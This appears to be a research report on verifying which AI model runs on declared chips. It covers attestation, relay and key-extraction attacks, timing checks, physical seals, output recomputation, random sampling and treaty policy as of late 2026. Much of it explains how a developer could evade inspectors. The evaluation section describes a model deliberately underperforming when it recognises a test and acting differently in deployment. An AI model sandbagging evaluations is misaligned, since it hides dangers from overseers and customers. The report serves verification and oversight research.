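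This is a practical example of the time claim failing, because a hash taken at startup would still match the registry. Proof that confidential mode is on would help the inspector, since that mode should stop the host from writing to GPU memory. Taking new hashes at times the developer cannot predict would also help.

### A genuine chip in the wrong place

Even if every key stays secret and every chip works as designed, the developer can mislead the inspector about where the chips are. For example, the developer could move the eight declared GPUs and their host to a second building and put other hardware in the rack.

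1. The inspector sends a nonce to the declared address.
2. A computer there forwards it to the second building.
3. The declared chips hash the approved model and sign a genuine report.
4. The first building passes the report back to the inspector.

This is a relay. The fresh nonce, valid signatures and correct fingerprint show that the approved model is on the chips with those keys, but the hardware in the declared rack may be running something else.

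The developer gains more from a relay if the inspector checks only that the chips are genuine, because one compliant pod could then answer the checks for a hundred declared pods. If the inspector has a list of the chips' individual identity numbers, the developer needs a real chip for each number and can use the relay only to hide additional chips in the declared building.

Such a list is useful only if the inspector knows that each number belongs to a chip in the rack. Intel suggests that platform owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. The inspector would want to confirm the owner's claim in person, and could unplug the pod's network cables, connect a trusted laptop directly and ask each chip to sign a nonce. The answers would then have to come from inside the room, unless the developer had hidden a radio link or already extracted the keys.

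### Using delay to check location

After that visit, the inspector could use the speed of light to check that the chips have not moved. No signal travels faster than about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a quick answer puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = speed of light × (response time − shortest processing time) / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. The developer can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows, so a fast answer rules out distant locations, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy.

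An ordinary attestation is much too slow for this purpose. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, the CPU and GPU reports took between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds. If the inspector had to allow for that whole range, the developer would have up to 0.9 seconds of slack, enough for a signal to reach a chip 135,000 kilometres away and return, which is farther than the distance between any two places on Earth.

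The inspector could avoid this problem by timing a separate exchange instead of the signature. The chip and the inspector would first agree on a fresh secret, and the chip would sign a statement confirming it. The inspector would then send short random challenges, and the chip would immediately reply with values that depend on the secret. Only these replies have to be fast, and simple circuits could produce them with very little variation in timing.

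| Uncertainty in the response time | Greatest distance it allows |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km |
| 1 microsecond | 150 m |
| 100 nanoseconds | 15 m |

A timer elsewhere in the city might show that the chips are still in the region, which could be enough to check compliance with a rule about which country they may be in. To show that they are in the right hall, the inspector needs a timer inside the building. Even an uncertainty of 100 nanoseconds leaves many racks where the chips could be.

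This check depends on the same key and firmware as the attestation. If the developer has extracted the chip's key, a small device beside the timer can agree on the secret and answer every challenge, wherever the real chip is.

### Seals, enclosures and visits

Physical protection deals with problems that delay cannot. The simplest kind is a seal across the server's case, which the inspector photographs and checks at the next visit. A seal shows whether someone has opened the case since the inspector applied it, but it cannot reveal earlier changes. A well-equipped developer may also learn to copy or bypass the seal. TEE.fail reportedly takes three minutes, which suggests that even a gap in surveillance that short could matter.

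A tamper-evident enclosure, like the key-erasing one that Petrie and Aarne propose, covers more of the hardware. Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to design and manufacture suitable server enclosures. An enclosure also has to let heat and cables out. Whenever a technician opened it to replace a faulty part, the inspector would have to check the server and record its keys again.

A physically unclonable function could also help the inspector recognise an individual chip. This is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can reproduce. Cankaya, who designs verification systems for rival states, considers seals, cameras and such circuits useful but doubts that any of them will soon withstand attacks by a highly capable state. One difficulty is that the developer can buy the same equipment and practise attacks on it in secret until one works reliably.

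Cankaya therefore assumes that people or cameras will watch the equipment constantly, and that inspectors will examine random samples of it. Visits can reveal swapped servers and unexpected cables, but to find a change inside a chip, an inspector must take the chip to a laboratory and probably destroy it. The developer also worries that an inspector in the building might steal secrets or plant a device. Cankaya suggests that the developer could insist on inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another.

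### Could rival states rely on the same chip?

Researchers disagree about whether better chips could ever satisfy a treaty partner. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify an agreement with security features built into AI chips, backed up by other methods. A component inside the chip is best placed to monitor what the chip is doing, and Baker and colleagues expect this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin for error.

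They also describe the work it would take. Engineers would have to develop open-source designs for the parts that start the chip securely, protect its memory and resist tampering, so that experts from any state could look for flaws. Once chipmakers adopted those designs, inspectors would need a way to scan a finished chip's circuits and check that they match the published design code. If a scan could find every alteration, 300 matching scans of randomly chosen chips would give about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the chips had been altered.

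Cankaya doubts that a scan could find every alteration. Researchers have demonstrated sabotage that adds no circuits to a chip and leaves its layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. By Cankaya's account, nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI accelerators are far more complex, with tens of billions of transistors each.

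Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers give low priority to mutually trusted processors. The alternative is for each state to trust only its own devices, and for the two sides' devices to check one another. For instance, a glass splitter on a cable leaving the pod would send the same data to both sides' devices, which would hash it, and the two sides would compare the results. The splitter contains no electronics, so either side could cut it open in a laboratory to inspect it.

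To cheat without detection, the developer would have to make the inspector's device produce a false hash that looked right. Disabling the device would not be enough, because the inspector would notice the missing hashes. A state that wants to cheat secretly also has to succeed every time. If each attempt carried an independent 10% risk of discovery, a state that cheated 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting caught. Cankaya argues that imperfect checks can deter cheating if the penalty is large compared with the gain.

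Supporters of trusted chips can reply that external devices do not remove the problem. Baker and colleagues note that monitoring the traffic between chips has its own technical and security difficulties, and that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip. Cankaya accepts that the computers that later recompute samples of the developer's work need complex software, which gives an attacker more potential weaknesses to exploit. Cankaya's system would use separately trusted machines for this recomputation too, and compare their outputs.

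The inspector also cannot tell from a mismatch who or what caused it. A cosmic ray can flip a bit, and a developer caught cheating could blame such a fault. If the inspector treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya proposes that both sides look for common false alarms before the system goes into use, and agree in advance how to investigate.

Trusted chips would be clearly better for the narrower task of verifying what is in memory. A device on a network cable can monitor what enters and leaves the pod but cannot read chip 3's memory. Cankaya's system would add timed memory challenges, which each side could measure with its own clock. But nobody has yet shown that such challenges can distinguish chip 3 from a neighbour that holds a copy of its weights. A component that could read the memory directly would settle this, if both sides trusted its report.

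External devices could be deployed sooner than new chips, which would take years. Cankaya wants a system that states could add to existing data centres in weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Baker and colleagues expect that, until much more research is done, a determined state could get around both built-in features and external devices. They would combine several methods, including whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, so that a state would have to defeat all of them. This works only if the methods fail independently. The CPU and GPU reports don't, because a single stolen CPU key is enough to falsify the fingerprint.

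### When the maker's word is enough

A business customer who suspects a provider of serving a cheaper model has much less to fear than a treaty partner. Intel and NVIDIA gain nothing from the fraud and would lose sales if they helped with it. The provider could attempt a $1,000 attack to save some computing costs, but it would have to repeat the attack on many servers, keep its technicians quiet and risk a lawsuit. For most such customers, a valid attestation from a reputable chipmaker is probably enough.

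A developer has stronger motives to deceive a regulator than a customer, but a regulator has legal powers that a customer lacks. It can send inspectors without warning, seal servers, question employees under oath and impose fines. It can usually also trust the chipmaker, or at least investigate it. The main danger is then that the developer will tamper with genuine hardware, which physical checks address directly.

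When two rival states inspect each other, one of them may control the chipmaker. An American inspector at a Chinese pod might accept that NVIDIA and Intel built the chips honestly, and worry only about what had happened to them since. A Chinese inspector at an American pod with the same chips would also have to consider whether the makers had secretly helped the United States government. Even if the two pods produced equally valid reports, the American inspector would have better reason to believe the Chinese pod's report than the Chinese inspector would have to believe the American pod's.

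## Does a loaded model tell us what is running and whether it is safe?

Suppose the inspector fully trusts the hardware. The keys are secret, the chips are in the right rack, and all eight fingerprints match the registry. The inspector then knows that the approved weights are in the pod's memory. The regulator also wants to know whether those weights produced the answers customers received, and whether the system behaves as it did when the experts tested it.

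The approved weights can be in memory without producing any answers. The pod has room for a second 400 GB model, so the developer could leave the approved model idle and have an undeclared one answer every request. The approved weights would then be used only when the inspector asked for a hash. All eight measurements would still be correct and fresh, because the approved weights are in memory.

Cankaya's working paper distinguishes a memory challenge, which probes what a machine holds, from a network tap, which captures what goes in and out. An inspector needs evidence about the machine's answers to discover that the approved model is idle.

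### Tying an answer to the loaded model

The program that runs the model can sign its answers inside the same TEE that holds the model, as in PAL\*M (Chantasantitam et al.). In a conversation, PAL\*M also includes a hash of all the earlier prompts and replies, because they are part of the model's input for the next reply. If the developer attached a genuine quote to a different model's answer, the answer's hash would not match the one in the quote.

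A customer can check a quote for each answer. The inspector's task is harder because the developer could sign some answers and send others unsigned from the hidden model. The inspector would have to require a signature on every answer and compare the signatures with a record of everything that leaves the pod. Producing new CPU and GPU reports takes about a second, which is too slow to do for every answer in a busy service. The program could instead create a signing key inside the TEE, attest to it with one quote, and use it to sign each answer.

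An inspector who doesn't trust the chipmakers' keys can use a gateway that records traffic and have a random sample of the recorded answers recomputed in a guarded facility. In Cankaya's design, a small secure device holds the claimed result while a fast but untrusted machine does the calculation. The device never shows that machine the claimed result, because a compromised machine could copy it.

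### Why honest runs can differ

A recomputed answer may differ from the original even if the developer is honest, because rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. If every result is rounded to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and the order in which it adds them depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch size. The batch size changes with demand, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits (the scores for each possible next token) each time it runs. *MarginGate* (2026) compared batched runs with a fixed reference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest shift among the top 50 logits had a median of 0.33 and never exceeded 0.91. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median was 1.66 and the maximum 4.21.

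If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, a shift of this kind changes the choice only when the top two scores are close. But one different token changes the text the model reads next, so the rest of the answer may diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and gave 80 different answers.

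A verifier can stop these differences from building up by feeding the developer's whole answer to the reference copy. The copy then computes its scores at each position from the same preceding text as the original did. It can also process all the positions in parallel, which often makes checking the answer three to five times as fast as generating it.

### Detecting a substitute despite the differences

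Most services choose tokens partly at random, with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the verifier knows the seed, the reference copy should make nearly the same choices. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For the others, they calculated how strongly the reference preferred its own choice:

score = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T × gₚ)

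Here v is the token the verifier's copy would choose and p is the provider's token. Each ℓ is a logit and each g is random noise from the seed. T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise affects the choice of token. Rounding usually produces small scores, while a different model produces large ones more often.

The researchers tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. The method distinguished 4-bit weights from the original 16-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the cache in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method is far more sensitive than the text comparisons Cai and colleagues tried. However, none of these changes involved light retraining, which the inspector fears most.

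The test was weakest for Qwen3-30B-A3B when the researchers accepted several types of GPU as legitimate. The wider range of normal differences then hid a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. With the same hardware and software on both sides, the method detected this change within a few thousand tokens. An inspector would therefore get a more sensitive test by recomputing answers on a copy of the pod's setup.

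Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster method, in which the provider saves a compressed record of the model's internal values. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But these records show only that the approved model processed the text at some point. The developer could have the hidden model write an answer, then run that answer through the approved model to produce a perfect record. As with proofs of inference, the cost of the extra run would deter a provider trying to save money, but perhaps not a state. Checking the tokens against a seed makes this much harder, because the hidden model's text would have to match the approved model's choices.

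Customers of a closed model can't use either method, because both require the model's weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the provider can prove the comparison without revealing the model. The provider commits in advance to the full-precision model and to the logits behind each answer. An auditor posing as a customer then selects a few answers, and the provider proves how far their logits are from those of the committed model. A substitute model shifts these distances, and lower precision spreads them out. In the prototype, auditing slowed the service by about 1%.

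Even a weak test can work if the auditor repeats it often enough. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects only 1% of the dishonest answers, with no false alarms. For a 95% chance of catching the provider, the auditor needs

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 answers

Guo and colleagues assume that the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests and wouldn't spend extra computing power on cheating. The second assumption is more plausible in a commercial dispute than under a treaty.

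A verifier can save work by checking only part of each answer's calculation. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the values that pass between blocks of layers, and the client recomputes selected blocks inside a TEE. A completely different model would probably fail at almost any block, but an edit to one layer is easier to miss. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) uses proofs instead of recomputation. Its plan for a model with 70 billion parameters draws three of 161 pieces at random, so a single false piece has only a 1.9% chance of being checked. If the same piece were false in every answer, a verifier would need to check about 160 answers to have a 95% chance of finding it.

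### Recording enough to get identical results

Cankaya argues that verifiers don't have to tolerate rounding differences at all. In tests with ordinary serving software, repeated runs gave identical results if five things stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format the chips use
- the way the chips divide the model
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Normally, only the batch size changes while a model is running, so the developer would need to record one extra number per step. The main exception was software that lets parallel parts of a GPU add to the same total in whatever order they finish, which can make repeated runs differ. Cankaya found this in some programs for integer-quantised models. Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B matched with one such program and diverged with another.

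If answers can be recomputed exactly, any mismatch needs an explanation. If the developer misreported 0.1% of its answers, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false answer. Rounding can also expose hidden work. If the developer declared a batch of 20 requests but the chips processed 24, the extra requests might change the rounding in the declared answers, although neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same results.

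Some newer software gives the same result at every batch size. An earlier version reduced throughput by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports little overhead in its V4 models. Such software makes recomputation simpler but removes the clue about hidden requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding reveals the batch size. However, a hidden model that ran separately, between the declared batches, would not affect their rounding, so the inspector would still need to account for all the traffic leaving the pod.

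### What a hash of the weights leaves out

In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug in its serving software that had gone unnoticed for weeks. Karvonen and colleagues write that the bug kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault was outside the weights, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Measuring the software too would have identified the version in use, but would not have shown that it had a bug.

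Other parts of the system can also change how a model behaves. An attestation can cover many of them if the approved program measures them.

| Component | What an attestation can cover | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The hash of its weights | Whether the program applies it to a given answer |
| System prompt | The hash of the text or of a fixed template | The effect of text added later |
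| Sampling settings | Fixed values, or the values used for each answer | The effect of untested values |
| Safety filter | The filter's weights and the code that calls it | Whether it catches harmful requests |
| Tools | The code of local tools and the list of permitted ones | What outside services return |
| Serving software | The hash of the program and its configuration | Undiscovered bugs |

Song's proposal for checking commercial services commits the provider to its hidden prompts and sampling rule as well as its weights, but does not try to check whether a tool returns true information. PAL\*M has an entry for an adapter in its evidence about fine-tuning but no separate entry in its evidence about answers, so an inspector using PAL\*M would want to add one there.

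A safety filter, like a model, can be in memory with the right hash and still not be used, because the program may send some requests around it. To rule this out, the inspector has to read the approved program and confirm that every request and answer passes through the filter. If the filter runs on another server, that server needs its own attestation and a protected link to the pod.

Developers also change prompts and filters more often than weights. A system prompt that contains today's date has a new hash every day. The registry could list the hash of the template instead, and the approved program could fill in the date. Customers' instructions are harder to approve in advance, because there may be thousands of them.

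Part of the system may run outside the pod. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and memory, and a customer may run that scaffold on a private computer. Cankaya's example treaty would require states to get approval for scaffolds as well as models. An attestation from the pod could not show that a customer's scaffold was approved.

Even if every component matches, the developer may use the system for something forbidden, such as fraud or a secret influence campaign. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect. Checking whether a model is on a list is mechanical, but someone has to read the prompts and answers to judge what it is being used for.

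### Carrying an evaluation over to a deployed model

The evidence that a model is safe has to come from testing it. A hash can then show that the tested model is also the one in the pod. Scher and Thiergart describe how to do this from training onwards:

1. A verifier reruns parts of the declared training run and hashes the weights at the end.
2. During the evaluation, a TEE hashes the weights and the code that runs the model, and signs the hashes with the chip's private key.
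3. A TEE does the same when the developer deploys the model.
4. An inspector compares the hashes from the three stages.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of this method as medium and expected it to take one to four years. PAL\*M has since demonstrated signed evaluations and signed answers on one GPU, but has not demonstrated that they are secure against an owner who attacks the hardware.

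How much a match shows depends on what the experts tested. If they measured the most dangerous things the model could do without a filter, the result depends mainly on the weights, and removing the filter later would not invalidate it. If they measured how often the service refused harmful requests, the result also depends on the system prompt, the filter and the sampling settings, so the inspector needs matching hashes for those too.

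Companies often modify a model between outside testing and release, so the released model no longer matches the tested one. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of changes, so that a developer could show that the two differ by only a few edits. PAL\*M can provide some of this record. When a model is quantised, for example, PAL\*M signs the hashes of the model before and after the conversion. This shows where the new model came from, but the testers still have to decide whether their results apply to it. A few edits can remove a safeguard, so limiting their number or size is a poor substitute for retesting the model.

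Even when the hash matches that of an evaluated model, the evaluation may also have missed a danger. Scher and Thiergart list several ways this can happen. Experts may have too little time or access, or leave out a whole category of risk. Some dangers appear only when a model interacts with the world. Researchers may also find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after the tests are over, so an evaluation can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

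The developer, or the model itself, may also have underperformed on purpose during testing. A model that recognises a test could give harmless answers to the experts and harmful ones to customers with the same weights. The hash rules out a swap, but it can't rule out this change in behaviour, because the prompts in deployment differ from those in the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to prove that experts have seen everything a sufficiently advanced model can do.

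Regulators may therefore need to repeat evaluations as testing methods improve. If a later test reveals a danger that the first one missed, they can use the same hash to find the declared pods where the model is loaded.

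## How would a verifier check thousands of chips?

Suppose the developer declares 100,000 chips, in 12,500 pods like the one the inspector has been checking. The inspector's computer can request a signed report from every pod, but somebody has to visit a pod to unplug its cables, open its servers or watch a memory wipe. The inspector can visit only a sample of pods and has to draw conclusions about the rest.

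### What a random sample shows

Let p be the share of pods that break the rules. A pod chosen at random is compliant with probability 1 − p, so n random choices all land on compliant pods with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The inspector therefore catches at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Checks | Chance of a catch if 1% of pods cheat | Share of cheating pods that a clean result rules out with 95% confidence |
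|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | Above 3% |
| 300 | 95% | Above 1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.99% | Above 0.3% |

The formula does not depend on fleet size, so 300 checks are about as informative for a million pods as for 12,500. But the inspector may care more about the number of cheating pods than their share. In this fleet, 1% is 125 pods, or 1,000 chips, which could serve a hidden model to many customers. To rule out ten or more cheating pods with the same confidence, the inspector would have to check about 3,200 pods, a quarter of the fleet.

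These are counts of pods because the eight chips in a pod hold parts of one model. A developer who swaps the model changes all eight, so checking the whole pod counts as one random draw instead of eight. *Seal, Then Sample* applies the same rule to proofs of inference, counting a batch of requests that shares one random sample as one set of challenges.

The developer also has to decide where to cheat before learning which pods the inspector will choose. In an example from *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a cheat alters 100 of the 1,000 blocks in a computation and a client checks ten. The cheat cannot know in advance which blocks the client will check, or how many, and the client has about a 65% chance of catching the cheat. In a data centre, the developer could try to avoid a check by reporting that the chosen pod is down for repairs. The inspector should then visit the pod anyway and count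 a refusal as a failed check.

The table assumes that the test never misses. If the test catches a cheating pod with probability d, the chance of at least one catch falls to 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ. If it misses half the time and 1% of pods cheat, 300 checks have only a 78% chance of catching at least one. A clean result then rules out only cheating shares above 2%, and the inspector needs about 600 checks to rule out shares above 1%.

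Running more checks helps only if violations escape detection by chance. A developer who has extracted the attestation keys from its processors will pass every remote check, no matter how many the verifier runs.

Misses can also be partly due to chance. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect large training runs from a data centre's simulated power use. The best evasion varied the amount of work in each training step and hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the test caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. If the misses were independent, almost no run would stay hidden through all 288 observations in a day. Runs that escape once therefore probably tend to escape again, though the strict limit on false alarms may explain part of the difference. The method cannot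 identify which model is being trained.

### Swaps between checks

The second sampling problem is that the developer could swap models between checks. The pod can load a 400 GB model from host memory in about 0.8 seconds, or from one fast SSD in about half a minute. If the inspector checks every pod on the hour, the developer could start loading the approved model from the SSD half a minute early, pass the check, and spend the next half minute reloading the hidden model. The hidden model would be available for 59 minutes of every hour, and the pod would still pass every check.

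If the checks come at random times, the inspector can use the same formula as for pods, with p as the share of time that the hidden model is loaded. At an average of one check an hour, 300 checks of a pod take 12.5 days. If they all come back clean, the inspector can be 95% confident that the hidden model was loaded for no more than about three hours in that period. A single swap lasting an hour has a 63% chance of overlapping with a check, but one lasting five minutes has only an 8% chance.

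The next check has to be equally likely at every moment. If the inspector promised exactly one check at a random minute of each hour, a developer who was checked at five past would know that no other check was coming until the next hour began.

A surprise challenge also fails if the developer has time to load the approved model after it arrives. Producing the CPU and GPU reports takes about a second, which could be long enough to swap the model in from host memory unless the approved program prevents it. Harack and colleagues suggest a memory challenge that takes at most about 50 milliseconds. If the chips cannot process the whole model that quickly, the challenge could cover a random part of the weights. A neutral data centre with a copy of the model could check the answers in batches later.

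In a large fleet, when an inspector challenges one pod, another pod with the same weights could respond in its place. Harack and colleagues therefore propose challenging all the declared inference chips at once, which would briefly slow them all down.

Continuous logging could fill the gaps between checks. Whenever the hardware loads a model, it permanently records the model's fingerprint and the time in what Harack and colleagues call a model tenancy ledger. The inspector can read the ledger remotely or on a visit. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could secure it without relying on the chip's private key. The ledger would also miss training that changes the weights already in memory. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose continuously records network traffic instead.

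| Method | What a clean record supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checks at fixed times | The approved model was loaded at those times | The developer can swap models in between |
| Checks at unpredictable times | The approved model was loaded most of the time | Short swaps often escape |
| Continuous log | The hardware loaded only approved models | The developer may be able to falsify or bypass the log |

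### Telling faults from cheating

With this many checks, some honest pods will fail a check. Harack and colleagues warn that anyone introducing such a scheme on tens of thousands of chips should plan for digital errors. If a fault spoils one honest check in 10,000, and the inspector's computer checks all 12,500 pods every hour, it will receive about 30 false alarms a day.

Less exact tests would produce many more false alarms. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, using measurements of the electric current GPUs draw. If it wrongly flagged 3% of honest pods, one round of checks would produce 375 false alarms. The paper also describes a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The verifier gets temporary access to the developer's hardware and records the electrical signature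 of each permitted workload. Later measurements should match one of those signatures, but a software update could presumably change the signatures.

A memory fault, a software update and a deliberate swap can all produce a wrong hash, but they tend to leave different traces. A fault usually affects a few bytes on one chip. An update is likely to change many pods in the same way at about the same time, although a developer could time a swap to coincide with one. Simply repeating a failed check is risky, because both a temporary fault and a hidden model can be gone by the second attempt. The parties could agree on steps such as these:

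1. The developer stops the pod and leaves its memory and logs untouched.
2. The inspector sends a new challenge to that pod and to others that run the same software.
3. Trusted code compares the hashes of individual tensors with the expected ones to find out where the memory differs and by how much.
4. The inspector compares the result with updates and repairs that the developer reported before the check.
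5. If the difference is still unexplained, a guarded facility examines a copy of the memory, and inspectors examine the hardware.

The developer could refuse to cooperate at any of these steps. Baker and colleagues suggest defining refusal as a violation in itself, or presuming that it indicates one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, a developer who had been caught could reload the pod and blame a fault.

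The parties might also agree on how many unexplained faults to tolerate. If the limit were ten a day, a developer with reliable hardware could use the allowance to cheat. The parties should therefore base the limit on tests of honest pods, and lower it as engineers find and fix the common causes of faults.

### Deterring a prover who has to stay hidden

Cankaya uses a term from cryptography, the covert adversary, for a prover who will exploit gaps in a verification system but complies if detection is likely enough. Such a prover is easier to deter than one who doesn't mind getting caught. Cheating is a bad bet if

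chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from cheating

Deterring cheating can take far fewer checks than proving that violations are rare. If the penalty is ten times the gain, the chance of getting caught only has to be a little over 10%. With a perfect test and 1% of pods cheating, 11 random checks are enough.

Frequent false alarms weaken this argument because they give the developer an excuse. Suppose the developer can explain away nine out of ten real violations as faults. Even if the inspector detected every violation, the chance of a penalty would be only 10%, and the expected penalty would just equal the gain. With 11 checks, the expected penalty would be about a tenth of the gain. Cankaya similarly argues that apparently random variation in a model's outputs gives a dishonest prover plausible deniability. Recomputing answers exactly removes that excuse, but the developer could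 still blame hardware faults or undeclared updates.

The inequality also depends on amounts that nobody can measure well. A company may lose its licence or its customers if it is caught, but a state that expects a decisive military advantage might accept almost any penalty. For such a state, the inspector needs a high chance of detecting a violation early enough for other states to respond.

### How close are these methods to use?

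Scher and Thiergart allowed one to four years for using TEEs to match a model across evaluation and deployment, a period that ends in November 2028 at the latest. They described the technology as "very close" to ready for production. They were unsure whether existing chips could be made secure enough, and the 2025 attacks on Intel and AMD processors make that look less likely for servers that a developer can open.

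One obstacle is the H100's limit of one GPU for confidential computing. The Blackwell systems in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reduce this obstacle, and their GPUs release session keys only after attestation succeeds. Researchers have also built PAL\*M and the memory challenge of Monfared and colleagues, but tested each on only one GPU at a time, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms across thousands of pods.

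Monitors outside the main chip are less developed. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found no working prototype in 2026.

Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that more robust systems covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. They think most of the technology already exists, and that the hard part is getting states to install it together. Baker and colleagues emphasise the technical gaps more. Because many of the technologies have not been built or stress-tested, they call for research funding, pilot programmes and organised attempts to break the proposed systems. Whistleblower programmes need much less preparation, and a single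 employee may know about cheating that a random sample would miss.

### What the rules require in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no law, agreement or company commitment appears to require a developer to attest which model is loaded on its chips. Companies that offer attestation do so voluntarily, mostly to protect customers' data.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is one of the closest existing commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). An auditor could ask a company for attestations, but the company could refuse without breaking a law.

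An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Attestation could help show that the model a company later runs is the one the government reviewed.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require hardware checks to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says the checks could be inspections, company attestations or signals that reveal a chip's location. "Attestation" here apparently means a company's own statement. A chip in the right country could pass with any model in its memory. Senators were considering the bill, along with two others, for the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense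 Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip measures for that package, but they were still proposals.

The bill's inspections could also be predictable, like the hourly check. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A company that knew the date could move incriminating equipment first. The bill would require the first security mechanisms within a year of becoming law, but might not require stronger ones for about four years.

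An optional provision would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory because the records could help verify a treaty. A future inspector could use them to independently check the developer's list of declared chips, the source of every random sample.
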